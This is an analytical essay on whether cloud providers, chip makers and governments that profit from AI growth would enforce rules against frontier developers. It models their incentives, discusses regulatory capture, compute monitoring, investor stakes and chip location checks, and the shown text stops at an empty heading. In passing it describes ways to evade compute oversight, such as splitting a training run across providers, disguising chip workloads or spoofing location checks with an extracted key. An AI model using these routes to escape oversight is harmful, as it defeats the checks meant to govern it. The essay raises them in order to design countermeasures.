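# Whether those who would enforce AI rules share the incentives of AI development

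## What enforcement of AI rules requires and what a shared incentive is

A rule on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be a law that demands safety tests before release, a clause in a cloud-computing contract or a treaty limit on the size of training runs. It binds a company only if somebody can penalise the company for breaking it. An enforcer here means any body that can penalise an AI developer for breaking a rule, whether or not the law requires that body to act. Governments are the usual candidates, but insurers, auditors and groups of states acting under a treaty could also be enforcers. So could cloud companies and chip makers, because they control compute, the chips and data centres that developers need to train and run their models. Many of these bodies gain money or power from the growth of AI, so it is uncertain whether they would act against a frontier developer, meaning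 a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

### Seeing a breach, having leverage, being willing

To enforce a rule, an enforcer must be able to detect breaches and must have leverage, meaning something it can withhold or impose, such as computing power, a contract, insurance cover, a certificate or market access. It must also be willing to use that leverage despite the harm to its own interests. The discussion below focuses on willingness and covers detection and leverage only where they affect it.

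Arms control met the same problem early. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences larger than its gains. A year later he asked who would impose those consequences. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts that Iklé expected the injured country might detect a violation and still let it pass, because a response would endanger long-term policies that seemed more important than punishing an accomplished fact. Drawing on the next four decades, Roberts added that a breach of a treaty with many members often threatens few of them, and the rest stay out of it. For example, Middle Eastern parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states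 showed little interest in Iraq.

Private bodies also enforce rules, usually by refusing to deal with those who break them. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, pointed out that the latent threat of losing future business keeps most parties to their contracts. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) describes accountants, lawyers and bankers as gatekeepers, the business ethics term for firms whose withdrawal would hurt most. Corporations cannot function without gatekeepers' cooperation, so gatekeepers can prevent serious misconduct by withholding it. But they exist to sell services for a fee, and policing clients is at best a secondary activity. An auditor who finds a problem and refuses to sign the accounts may well lose the client.

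Unwillingness can also undermine detection. If cloud companies were legally required to report on the developers who rent their machines, the regulator would depend on what they chose to report. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes such a role for compute providers, acknowledges that a provider and a developer with close financial ties have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, since both gain from rapid progress in AI.

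### What it means to share the incentives of AI development

"The incentives of AI development" are those of the people and companies who build and sell AI, who profit from more compute, wider use and faster release. OpenAI's early history shows how strong these incentives can be. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit that described itself as free of any need to generate financial return. Just over three years later, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, it moved to a "capped-profit" structure, saying it had to increase its spending on compute and talent quickly.

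An enforcer shares these incentives when it benefits from the same things. Its stake is whatever it gains from AI development, which could be revenue, shares, taxes, military advantage or political credit. The Just Security essay warns that those with the greatest leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, while those with the greatest interest have the least leverage. That may be true of some bodies but not others. A cloud company with a large shareholding in its customer is in a different position from a tax authority, and both differ from an insurer that would have to pay for an accident. Listing what each would have to weigh makes them easier to compare.

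### A decision rule for the enforcer

Suppose an enforcer sees a breach and can do something about it. It acts when

pL + qF > R + S

The enforcer weighs pL + qF, its reasons to act, against R + S, the costs of acting. pL is the expected loss it avoids by acting, where p is the reduction in the probability of some harm and L is the part of that harm that would fall on the enforcer. qF is the expected cost of doing nothing, where q is the chance of being penalised for inaction and F is the size of the penalty. R is the profit the enforcer loses by acting, and S is the fall in the value of its stake. Becker and Stigler (1974) made an earlier comparison of this kind in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, setting the gain from a bribe against the chance of being caught.

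A hypothetical cloud provider earns $10 billion a year from one developer at a 30% margin. It also owns 20% of that developer, which investors value at $500 billion. A rule requires the provider to halt the developer's work for three months, which would cut the valuation by 5%. The halt would also lower the chance of a $10 trillion harm by one percentage point, and $50 billion of that harm would fall on the provider.

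| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R, profit lost by acting | $10bn × 30% × ¼ year | $0.75bn |
| S, fall in the stake | 20% × 5% × $500bn | $5bn |
| pL, own expected loss avoided | 1% × $50bn | $0.5bn |
| Expected harm avoided for everyone | 1% × $10tn | $100bn |

Halting the developer costs the provider $5.75 billion and saves it $0.5 billion. The provider therefore acts only if the expected penalty for not acting, qF, exceeds $5.25 billion, even though halting the developer would avoid $100 billion in expected harm. If the provider expects an even chance of being penalised, the penalty has to exceed $10.5 billion. If it expects a one-in-ten chance, the penalty has to exceed $52.5 billion, while the provider makes $3 billion a year from this customer.

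Most of the provider's reluctance comes from the shares. Without them, it would need an expected penalty of only $0.25 billion, which an ordinary fine could supply. Penalties would also be unnecessary if the provider bore enough of the harm itself. For pL to cover the whole cost, L would have to be above $575 billion, or 5.75% of the harm instead of 0.5%.

The numbers are invented, and the rule is incomplete. It assumes that enforcers act on expected value, but some firms and officials will act because they think they ought to, or because the law requires it, without weighing the fine. It also takes p as given, though p will be the most disputed number in practice. If the developer can move to another provider within a week, p is close to zero and there is little case for acting alone. A body that would lose $5 billion by believing in a danger also has some reason to doubt it. For governments,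 R and S come partly in votes and military strength, which nobody can confidently convert into dollars. The rule is therefore more useful for locating the source of a body's reluctance than for predicting exactly what it will do.

It also does not assume that enforcers are lenient. Landes and Posner modelled private enforcers who keep the fines they win, and found that they enforce too much. Lawmakers set fines above the harm done because they expect to catch only some offenders, hoping to save on policing, but a profit-seeking enforcer responds to the high fine by spending more on catching people. In the terms used here, R is negative because the enforcer makes money by acting. Landes and Posner noted that a public enforcer need not respond this way, because it does not have to maximise profit. An enforcer's behaviour depends heavily on how it is paid, and the worry about AI is that many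 of the likely enforcers make money from its growth.

### Conflict of interest

People tend to confuse three different terms for a compromised enforcer. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says a public official has a conflict of interest when the official has private interests that could improperly influence how they perform their public duties. Because the influence only has to be possible, the conflict exists before anybody has behaved badly, and it may never lead to bad behaviour. The same applies to a private body with a duty to enforce. The cloud provider in the example has a conflict of interest from the day it holds both the shares and the duty to halt, even if it would in fact comply. The OECD warns that private interests can end up capturing the policy process if nobody detects and manages such conflicts.

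### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is that further step, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates rather than the public. The classic source is the Chicago economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase. Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

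Stigler treats regulation as something with a demand and a supply. On the demand side, an industry can want four things from the state, which has a power to coerce that no firm has: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and help in fixing prices. Cash is the least attractive where new firms can enter freely, because every entrant takes a share. Stigler used this to explain American oil import quotas. They cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when by his figures $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry as much, but refiners would have had to share the cash with new firms. Control over entry doesn't have this drawback. Stigler observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

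Political parties are on the supply side, and they need votes and resources, both of which an industry can offer. Voters could in principle refuse the bargain, since together they lose more than the industry gains, but each voter loses only a little on each of many policies, so studying them all isn't worth the effort. In Stigler's account, the political system therefore acts on strong preferences and filters out weak ones.

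He tested the demand side using the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so trucks competed less with trains) and where roads were better. These three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is reasonable evidence that interests shape rules, but also that railways did not get everything they wanted, since farmers and the state of the roads mattered too.

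Later writers kept the mechanism but stated it with less certainty. An essay in ProMarket says Stigler overclaims with the words "as a rule". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that a rule can improve safety on balance and still favour incumbents, as when large drug companies bear the cost of proving that a medicine works far more easily than small ones do. A licence for frontier AI models could likewise be both useful and anticompetitive.

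*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) surveys models of what happens inside the regulator. One family, following Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, has three tiers: a government, an agency and a firm. The agency can learn things about the firm that the government cannot, so the firm gains by rewarding the agency for staying silent. Other models in the survey involve threats, lobbyists who supply information, and the revolving door between agencies and industry. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz) shows that the revolving door does not require a deal. When a firm visibly hires friendly regulators, others can infer that friendliness is rewarded, and the practice becomes an industry norm that ordinary anti-corruption measures do not address.

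The informational channel looks especially relevant to AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation, concentrated resources and a knowledge gap between industry and regulator as conditions that favour capture, and notes that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for it. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) worried mainly about absent, weak or lopsided regulation, rather than the barriers to new entrants that Stigler described. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, as well as AI companies, to put pressure on a central AI regulator. These groups would be protecting livelihoods that AI threatens, so they would presumably push for stricter rules.

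With so many channels of influence, it is easy to see capture everywhere. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard, under which a claim of capture should state what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway commission, because such a body would come round to the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it does not meet this standard because it records only one man's prediction. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the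 benefits of regulation but leaves them positive. They suspect that the weak form is common.

Their definition of capture requires intent and action. Under it, a cloud provider that spares a developer to protect its own shares has not been captured, because nobody had to influence it. Disclosing lobbying would therefore not reveal the problem, and banning gifts would not fix it.

### Dual mandate

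A dual mandate requires one body both to promote an industry and to regulate it, as the United States once did with civilian nuclear power. The stake comes from the law, so in the decision rule the legislature itself has put something into S. Suppose a ministry had to attract AI investment and also license AI models. Every licence it refused would count against its record on attracting investment, even if no official had a private interest and no company lobbied.

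These problems have different remedies. An official or a firm with a conflict of interest can sell the shares or step aside from the decision. Fixing a dual mandate requires changing the statute. For capture, Stigler thought it useless to preach to commissioners or to the people who appoint them. He argued that the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and to reward commissioners on grounds unrelated to their services to the industry. Both steps change the terms of the inequality, and his advice also applies to private enforcers.

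### Why a stake is not indifference to safety

A body with money in AI still has a financial reason to care whether AI is safe, because an owner loses from a disaster and from a public backlash that brings bans or drives customers away. These losses belong in L. Suppose the harm in the worked example would also wipe out the developer's shares, so the provider loses its whole $100 billion holding on top of the $50 billion. Then pL rises from $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion, and the expected penalty needed to make the provider act falls from $5.25 billion to $4.25 billion.

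The holding therefore gives the owner reasons both for and against a halt. If the developer halts, the owner loses 5% of the holding's value for certain. If it does not, the owner faces an extra probability p of losing the whole holding. On balance, the shares are a reason to halt only if p is above five percentage points. The size of the holding does not affect this threshold, because a larger stake increases both losses in the same proportion. The threshold does depend on how markets would price a pause. If investors took the halt as a sign of prudence and marked the developer down by only 0.5%, the threshold would fall to half a percentage point, and in the example the shares would then be a reason to halt.

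The owner's fear of disaster is limited, though, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Beyond some point, a harm ten times larger adds nothing to L. Owners would probably be fairly attentive to harms that are frequent, traceable and embarrassing, and less attentive to rare harms large enough to ruin them many times over.

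## Cloud providers and the customers they would have to cut off

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the real counterparts of the hypothetical provider in the worked example. They run the largest cloud businesses, and each owns part of at least one frontier developer that rents machines from it. Together they hold two-thirds of a $600 billion market, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*. The main reason to ask them to help enforce AI rules is that they could stop a developer's work much faster than a regulator could win a court case.

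### Four jobs for a cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and his co-authors, proposes four jobs for cloud providers. As securers, they would protect a developer's model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and other secrets from theft. As record keepers, they would log how much computing each customer uses, so that investigators can trace a model to its maker after an accident. As verifiers, they would check who the customer is and whether its activity matches what it has declared. As enforcers, they would limit or withdraw computing when a customer breaks the rules.

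Suppose the law requires a developer to notify the government before a very large training run. The cloud provider asks for proof of the notice before it gives the developer access to the machines. If the developer says it will train several small models instead, the provider compares that declaration with the actual usage and reports any mismatch. The regulator then has a source besides the developer's word, and it deals with a handful of providers instead of searching for every developer. The proposal covers only customers with enough computing to build frontier systems, so most of a provider's customers would never notice it.

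### What billing and hardware data reveal

A provider cannot bill a customer without knowing which machines the customer had and for how long. Those two facts are enough for a rough upper limit on any training run:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

A United States executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that to reach that threshold, a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then among the fastest available, running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. Very few customers rent that much computing power, so a provider can use its invoices to rule out almost all of them.

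A developer could try to stay below the threshold by training for 30 days with one provider and then moving the partly trained model to a second and a third. Each provider would count only a third of the total. The proposed solution is to monitor the rate of computing as well as the total, since an order for 60,000 chips is conspicuous even if it lasts only a month. To catch a developer that splits its work into smaller pieces, providers would have to share information with each other.

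The upper limit is less useful for the biggest customers because they usually have enough machines to pass the threshold, so the provider also needs to know what the machines are doing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the stock-market filing described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of that computing went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

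Hardware data can help with that. Providers already monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep their data centres running properly, and some also record how busy each chip is. In 2024 a frontier training run was recognisable because tens of thousands of chips ran at a fairly constant load, exchanged data with each other in regular ways and sent little to the outside world, whereas a model that answers users' requests has to communicate with it continually.

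Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. One set of classifiers, using data from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. *Governing Through the Cloud* doubts that this result would carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers mostly generated the labelled examples themselves, on a few hardware set-ups. Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs a year and had to report 10 of them, a 5% error rate would flag about 50 jobs that did not need reporting, along with nine or ten that did. The provider would then have to question its customers to find out which were which.

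Customers can also disguise their work. They can't easily alter billing data, but they can change how a job uses the chips, though this would probably slow the job down. Ordinary technical progress also changes patterns of chip use, so a classifier that works one year may fail the next.

A provider can't tell what data a model learned from, whether the developer ran a required safety test, or how the model scored without opening the customer's code and data. Cloud contracts generally forbid that without permission or a legal order. Confidential computing might eventually help. It uses a sealed area on some chips, where a customer can run a program and prove one fact about it, such as that a particular test took place, without exposing anything else. Nobody had fully validated this for frontier training when Heim and his co-authors wrote.

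A cloud provider is therefore fairly well placed to enforce a limit on the size of training runs, or a rule that only licensed developers may start one. But many of the rules that people want for frontier AI are about what a model can do. The provider is badly placed to enforce those, and would have to act on somebody else's findings.

### What a provider could do about a breach

When a provider learns of a breach, it has several options short of expulsion. It can withhold machines until the developer shows that it has approval, slow a job down during an investigation, or shut down one job and leave the rest running. It can also close the account and report the customer. Providers routinely close the accounts of customers who don't pay. Blocking one particular model is much harder because the provider doesn't normally know which model is running.

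Amazon and Google could also stop selling a model that had broken a rule, an option the 2024 proposal does not discuss. Both sell Claude to their cloud customers, as Microsoft now does, and sales through the three companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Stopping sales would hurt the developer commercially without interrupting its training, but it would not address a danger that arises inside the developer's own laboratory.

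Providers can write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them without any new law. But *Governing Through the Cloud* says Congress would probably have to grant new powers before providers could be required to halt a developer, with formal rules on when developers lose access and a process for appeals.

### The American rule on foreign customers

The United States began to adopt a narrower version. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' existence and location. It also required cloud providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a model above the 10^26 threshold. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule to carry out the second requirement. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign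 customer, however small, and report the large training runs.

The draft let the government order a provider to restrict an account, or customers from an entire jurisdiction, if there was a pattern of malicious cyber activity. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that the draft did not let anyone stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous later. It also did not cover models built in the United States.

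The industry was divided about identifying customers. In 2023, Microsoft proposed that providers should know who their largest AI customers were. The same year, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a presidential advisory body made up of industry executives, objected to verifying all foreign customers. It argued that the checks would do little against cyber attacks, raise privacy problems and make American clouds less competitive. The two positions are compatible, since checking a few dozen very large customers costs far less than checking everyone. The objection about competitiveness is also partly commercial, because foreign customers who dislike the checks can rent elsewhere.

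The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the reports on training runs, but not the basis for the identity checks, which was an order Trump had signed at the end of his first term. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator still lists customer identification among the measures it wants lawmakers to adopt.

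If the draft rule had taken effect, it would have applied to the customers that providers had the least reason to treat leniently. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold their large stakes in American developers, and the rule contained no requirements about American customers.

### How much the providers have at stake

Microsoft owned about 24% of OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in that quarter, nearly 11% of its total sales. The sum includes payments for cloud services and a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, but Microsoft did not say how much came from each. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. By January 2026, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog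 of commercial orders, or about $280 billion, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*.

All three providers have invested in Anthropic. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon was to hold 14.7% of it and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon also had notes that would have raised its share to 23.8% if fully converted. At the offer price, Amazon's holding was worth about $159 billion and Google's about $147 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Microsoft announced a smaller investment of $5 billion in November 2025, along with a deal for $30 billion of Azure capacity, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*.

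In return, the developers have promised to spend heavily on their investors' computing capacity. Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to buy another $100 billion from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026). A rough way to gauge the size of the Amazon and Google contracts is to spread them evenly over their terms and compare the yearly amounts with annual cloud sales, estimated as four times sales in the third quarter of 2026.

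| Contract | Average per year | Provider's annualised cloud sales | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with Amazon, $110bn to 2036 | about $11bn | $184bn | 6% |
| OpenAI with Amazon, $100bn over eight years | $12.5bn | $184bn | 7% |
| Anthropic with Google, $114.5bn to 2033 | about $16bn | $123bn | 13% |

These averages are crude because payments will probably rise over time, cloud sales are growing quickly, and Anthropic's figures are minimums. The contracts' share of each company's order backlog may also differ from their share of its sales. Still, Amazon and Google look less dependent on a single developer than Microsoft is on OpenAI.

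The decision rule can now use real figures instead of invented ones. Suppose Amazon had to halt Anthropic's work for three months, and the halt again cut Anthropic's value by 5%. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, valued at the offer price, would lose about $8 billion. Amazon would also lose three months of Anthropic's payments, which average about $2.7 billion. AWS earns an operating profit of roughly 39 cents per dollar of sales, so the lost profit would be about $1 billion. The halt would cost Amazon around $9 billion in total. If Amazon expected only a one-in-ten chance of being penalised for refusing, and ignored its own exposure to an accident, the penalty would have to be about $90 billion to offset that cost.

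The lost profit might be smaller than this. Anthropic owes its minimum payments even for idle machines, so Amazon might still collect them after a suspension caused by Anthropic's own breach, depending on the contract. A regulator could require developers to keep paying during a lawful halt, which would bring R close to zero but would not reduce the loss on the shares.

There is also a case that Amazon could bear the loss. Its Anthropic shares were worth about 5% of its own market value, so a 5% fall in Anthropic would reduce Amazon's value by roughly 0.3%. Anthropic's share price rose by 38% on its first day of trading, which added about $55 billion to the value of Amazon's holding. A loss of $8 billion is small compared with that gain.

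Reported profits are more sensitive to Anthropic's value. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of about $53.4 billion, mostly from its Anthropic investment, according to Globes' *דוחות אמזון מאכזבים; המניה נופלת במסחר המאוחר*. AWS as a whole earned $17.8 billion in operating income the following quarter. An executive whose pay depends on quarterly earnings might be more reluctant to shut down Anthropic than a long-term Amazon shareholder would be.

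### The competition inquiry and what it left out

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024 and published its report a year later. The inquiry covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (Lee, 2026) says that the report documented shareholdings, revenue-sharing arrangements and developers' promises to spend the investors' money on their clouds. The FTC was concerned that developers would find it increasingly costly to switch providers, and that a company strong in one layer of the industry could use its position to shut out rivals in another.

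Lee describes how the money circulates. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, reportedly much of it as credits for Azure. OpenAI spent the credits on training, Microsoft recorded the usage as cloud revenue, and the revenue growth supported the share price that justified further investment. A cloud company that cut off such a customer would therefore also lose some of the growth supporting its share price. Nvidia has similar arrangements with companies that buy its chips.

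When chips were scarce, the big cloud companies gave firms they had invested in priority over smaller start-ups, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's account of the FTC's work. This suggests that investment influences who gets computing, and the people who decide that would presumably also decide who loses it. The evidence is indirect, because favouring a business partner in a shortage breaks no safety rule. A provider might also favour its largest customers even without owning shares in them.

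The FTC limited its study to competition. Lee complains that it did not examine whether these deals inflate the apparent demand for computing. The study also did not examine whether an investor would enforce a safety rule against its own customer. Lee proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American financial markets, require cloud companies to publish the share of their revenue that comes from firms they have invested in. The disclosure is meant to inform investors, but a safety regulator could also use it to see which providers had the most to lose by acting against those firms.

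Providers may also be too eager to enforce. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their own AI models, so the power to suspend developers would let them suspend competitors. Anthropic warned investors that its dependence on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The Decoder reported that Microsoft said it allocates scarce chips to its own products first, then to its research teams, and then to Azure customers. Because providers have reasons to be either too lenient or too strict, their bias is hard to predict. Amazon has far more invested in Anthropic than it has earned from its own models, so it seems more likely to be lenient with Anthropic. A developer in which no provider held shares would face a greater risk of overly strict enforcement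 by a competitor.

### When providers have withdrawn service

Cloud companies have cut off customers before, usually under outside pressure. In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing American diplomatic cables, after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted the company. Amazon denied that the government had prompted its decision and cited its terms of service. In January 2021 it suspended Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, days after the attack on the US Capitol. Amazon said Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler returned with another host about a month later.

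In a third case, the law prompted the cutoff. Microsoft suspended email and other office services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, in July 2025, shortly after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi. Companies that fail to act on sanctions risk costly penalties, and Microsoft appears to have suspended service before arguing over whether it had to.

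The most instructive case for AI is Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft employees were already protesting against the company's work for the military. Microsoft opened a review, and in September it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It said that it had relied on its own business records for the review and had not opened the customer's data.

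Limits on what a provider can see mattered here. Microsoft's records could support parts of the allegation once journalists had made it, but the company had not raised the alarm itself. The Guardian's sources also said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft ended its own involvement without stopping the practice, and p in the decision rule would have been close to zero.

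These cases show that providers can withdraw service quickly and will sometimes do so even if it upsets a government or a political movement. They are weak evidence of how providers would treat frontier developers, because none of these customers brought in close to a tenth of its provider's sales, and no provider held a valuable stake in its customer.

A frontier developer would also find it harder to move than Parler did. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it has, and few other companies could replace a lost supplier at short notice. But Anthropic already rents from all three large providers and uses four families of chips, so losing one supplier would slow it down but not stop it. OpenAI has also become less dependent on a single provider. An April 2026 agreement lets it use other clouds while it pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, according to Infobae.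 Microsoft has lost some of its leverage over OpenAI but kept most of its stake.

### Developers that own their data centres

There may be no separate cloud provider to enforce the rules. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres, so the provider and the developer are the same company. Meta also runs large data centres for its own use. If other developers build their own, a system that relies on cloud providers would still cover other customers but miss the companies it was meant for.

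*Governing Through the Cloud* anticipates part of this. It would apply the same duties to companies that supply computing to themselves, so that a firm could not escape them by calling its usage internal. This solves the problem of legal definition, but the provider is no longer independent of the developer. Google's data-centre staff could measure a Gemini training run, probably better than an outsider could, but they would then have to report their own employer. In the earlier worked example, a halt would cost the provider $25 billion if it owned all of the developer, compared with $5 billion if it owned 20%, before counting any effect on the managers' careers.

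The remedies proposed for closely linked firms rely on outsiders, and include government spot checks, whistleblower protections, licences for the providers themselves, and a registry of who owns advanced chips. Competition authorities could also limit the closest partnerships. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator goes further and favours structural separation, a tool from utility regulation that stops one company from owning both the infrastructure and the businesses that depend on it. Separating Google's cloud from its AI models would restore an intermediary, but it would be a very large intervention for that purpose alone. With lighter measures, the government has to do most of the enforcing itself.

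The objection is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, at least for some years. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google run to 2036 and 2033 respectively, so other companies will operate much of its hardware until then. Anthropic could still gain direct control of more machines, since its purchase commitments and leases came to about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The long contracts help enforcement by keeping the intermediary in place, but they also preserve its interest in the developer's growth.

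Cloud providers can also lose the ability to cut off customers when models are moved out of the cloud after training. Observer reports that in December 2026 AWS began letting some customers run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in their own data centres, on equipment that AWS still operates. AWS might keep some ability to intervene there, but it would have none over a copy of Ergo, the coding model Amazon released the same week, once a customer had downloaded it to a private machine.

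### Compliance systems and other customers

Defenders of the proposal can answer that large providers already do this kind of work. They are legally required to detect and report child sexual abuse material, to protect personal data under European law and, in some places, to restrict terrorist content. They also keep detailed customer records and refuse service under sanctions law. Adding a few dozen frontier customers to these systems would be cheap for a company with $184 billion in annual cloud sales, but much harder for a small provider.

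This is a good answer to doubts about providers' competence but a less convincing one to doubts about their willingness, because the existing duties mostly concern customers they can easily afford to lose. A sanctioned refiner or a user with illegal images is worth far less to Microsoft than OpenAI is. Sanctions law also includes a credible penalty for the intermediary, which AI rules mostly lack, and the experience of banks suggests that this penalty matters a great deal.

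A provider also risks losing other customers. OpenAI made up 45% of Microsoft's backlog, but the other 55% was worth about $350 billion and came from companies in many industries. An insurer such as Allianz, where about 100,000 employees a month use an assistant built on Amazon's services, might reconsider its supplier if Amazon had helped a developer falsify safety reports. A provider could lose more in ordinary business than it earns in profit from any one AI developer, so in principle this risk could outweigh its stake in the developer.

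But those customers would have to find out, and then blame the provider enough to make an expensive move. Many also worry that a provider will inspect their work or disconnect them without good reason. They pay for a promise that it won't, and foreign customers have particular reason to worry. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. If a provider shut down a famous customer on a regulator's orders, it might convince some clients that it was honest but make others worry about their own security. Narrow rules with published grounds for a shutdown would reduce that worry, because a retailer or a hospital could see that the rules did not apply to it.

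## Chip makers and export controls

A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to cut it off, but it still needs chips, which very few companies can supply. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Google designs its own AI chips, but TSMC makes those too. A government with influence over these few companies could limit the computing of almost any developer in the world, so chips are often named as the strongest point of control. Chips are also easier to control than models, which a thief can copy in minutes, because they are physical objects that only a factory can make.

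Chip makers can only refuse future orders, so their enforcement takes effect more slowly than that of cloud providers. A refusal would hurt a frontier developer as its rivals moved to newer chips, but the developer could keep using the chips it already had.

So far the United States has used this leverage against countries, mainly China, whose access to advanced AI chips it has restricted since 2022. These controls don't let anyone withhold chips from an American developer that skips a safety test, but they show how chip makers, and the government that licenses their exports, behave when a rule costs them money.

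### How a chip could prove where it is

An export licence names a destination, and location verification is meant to show that the chip is still there. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method, which uses "landmark" servers at known positions. A landmark sends the chip a message, which would normally include a fresh random number. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number shows that the reply is not an old recording. The server also times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

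distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 150 km of distance. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip registered in Malaysia and receives a signed reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. China's southern coast is about 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China. Signals travel through cables at about two-thirds the speed of light and rarely in a straight line, so the chip is probably much closer than 1,500 km.

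A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested line. A chip that a smuggler has disconnected from the internet will not reply at all, so someone has to visit in person when no reply comes. The method also fails if somebody extracts the secret key, because a computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China.

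Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip, since a company can rent computing abroad without importing any components (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). It also would not show whether the chip was training a model or answering users' requests. Location checks suit rules about where chips may go, perhaps including a future treaty, but enforcing a limit on training runs would require other evidence too.

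### What Nvidia gains from AI growth

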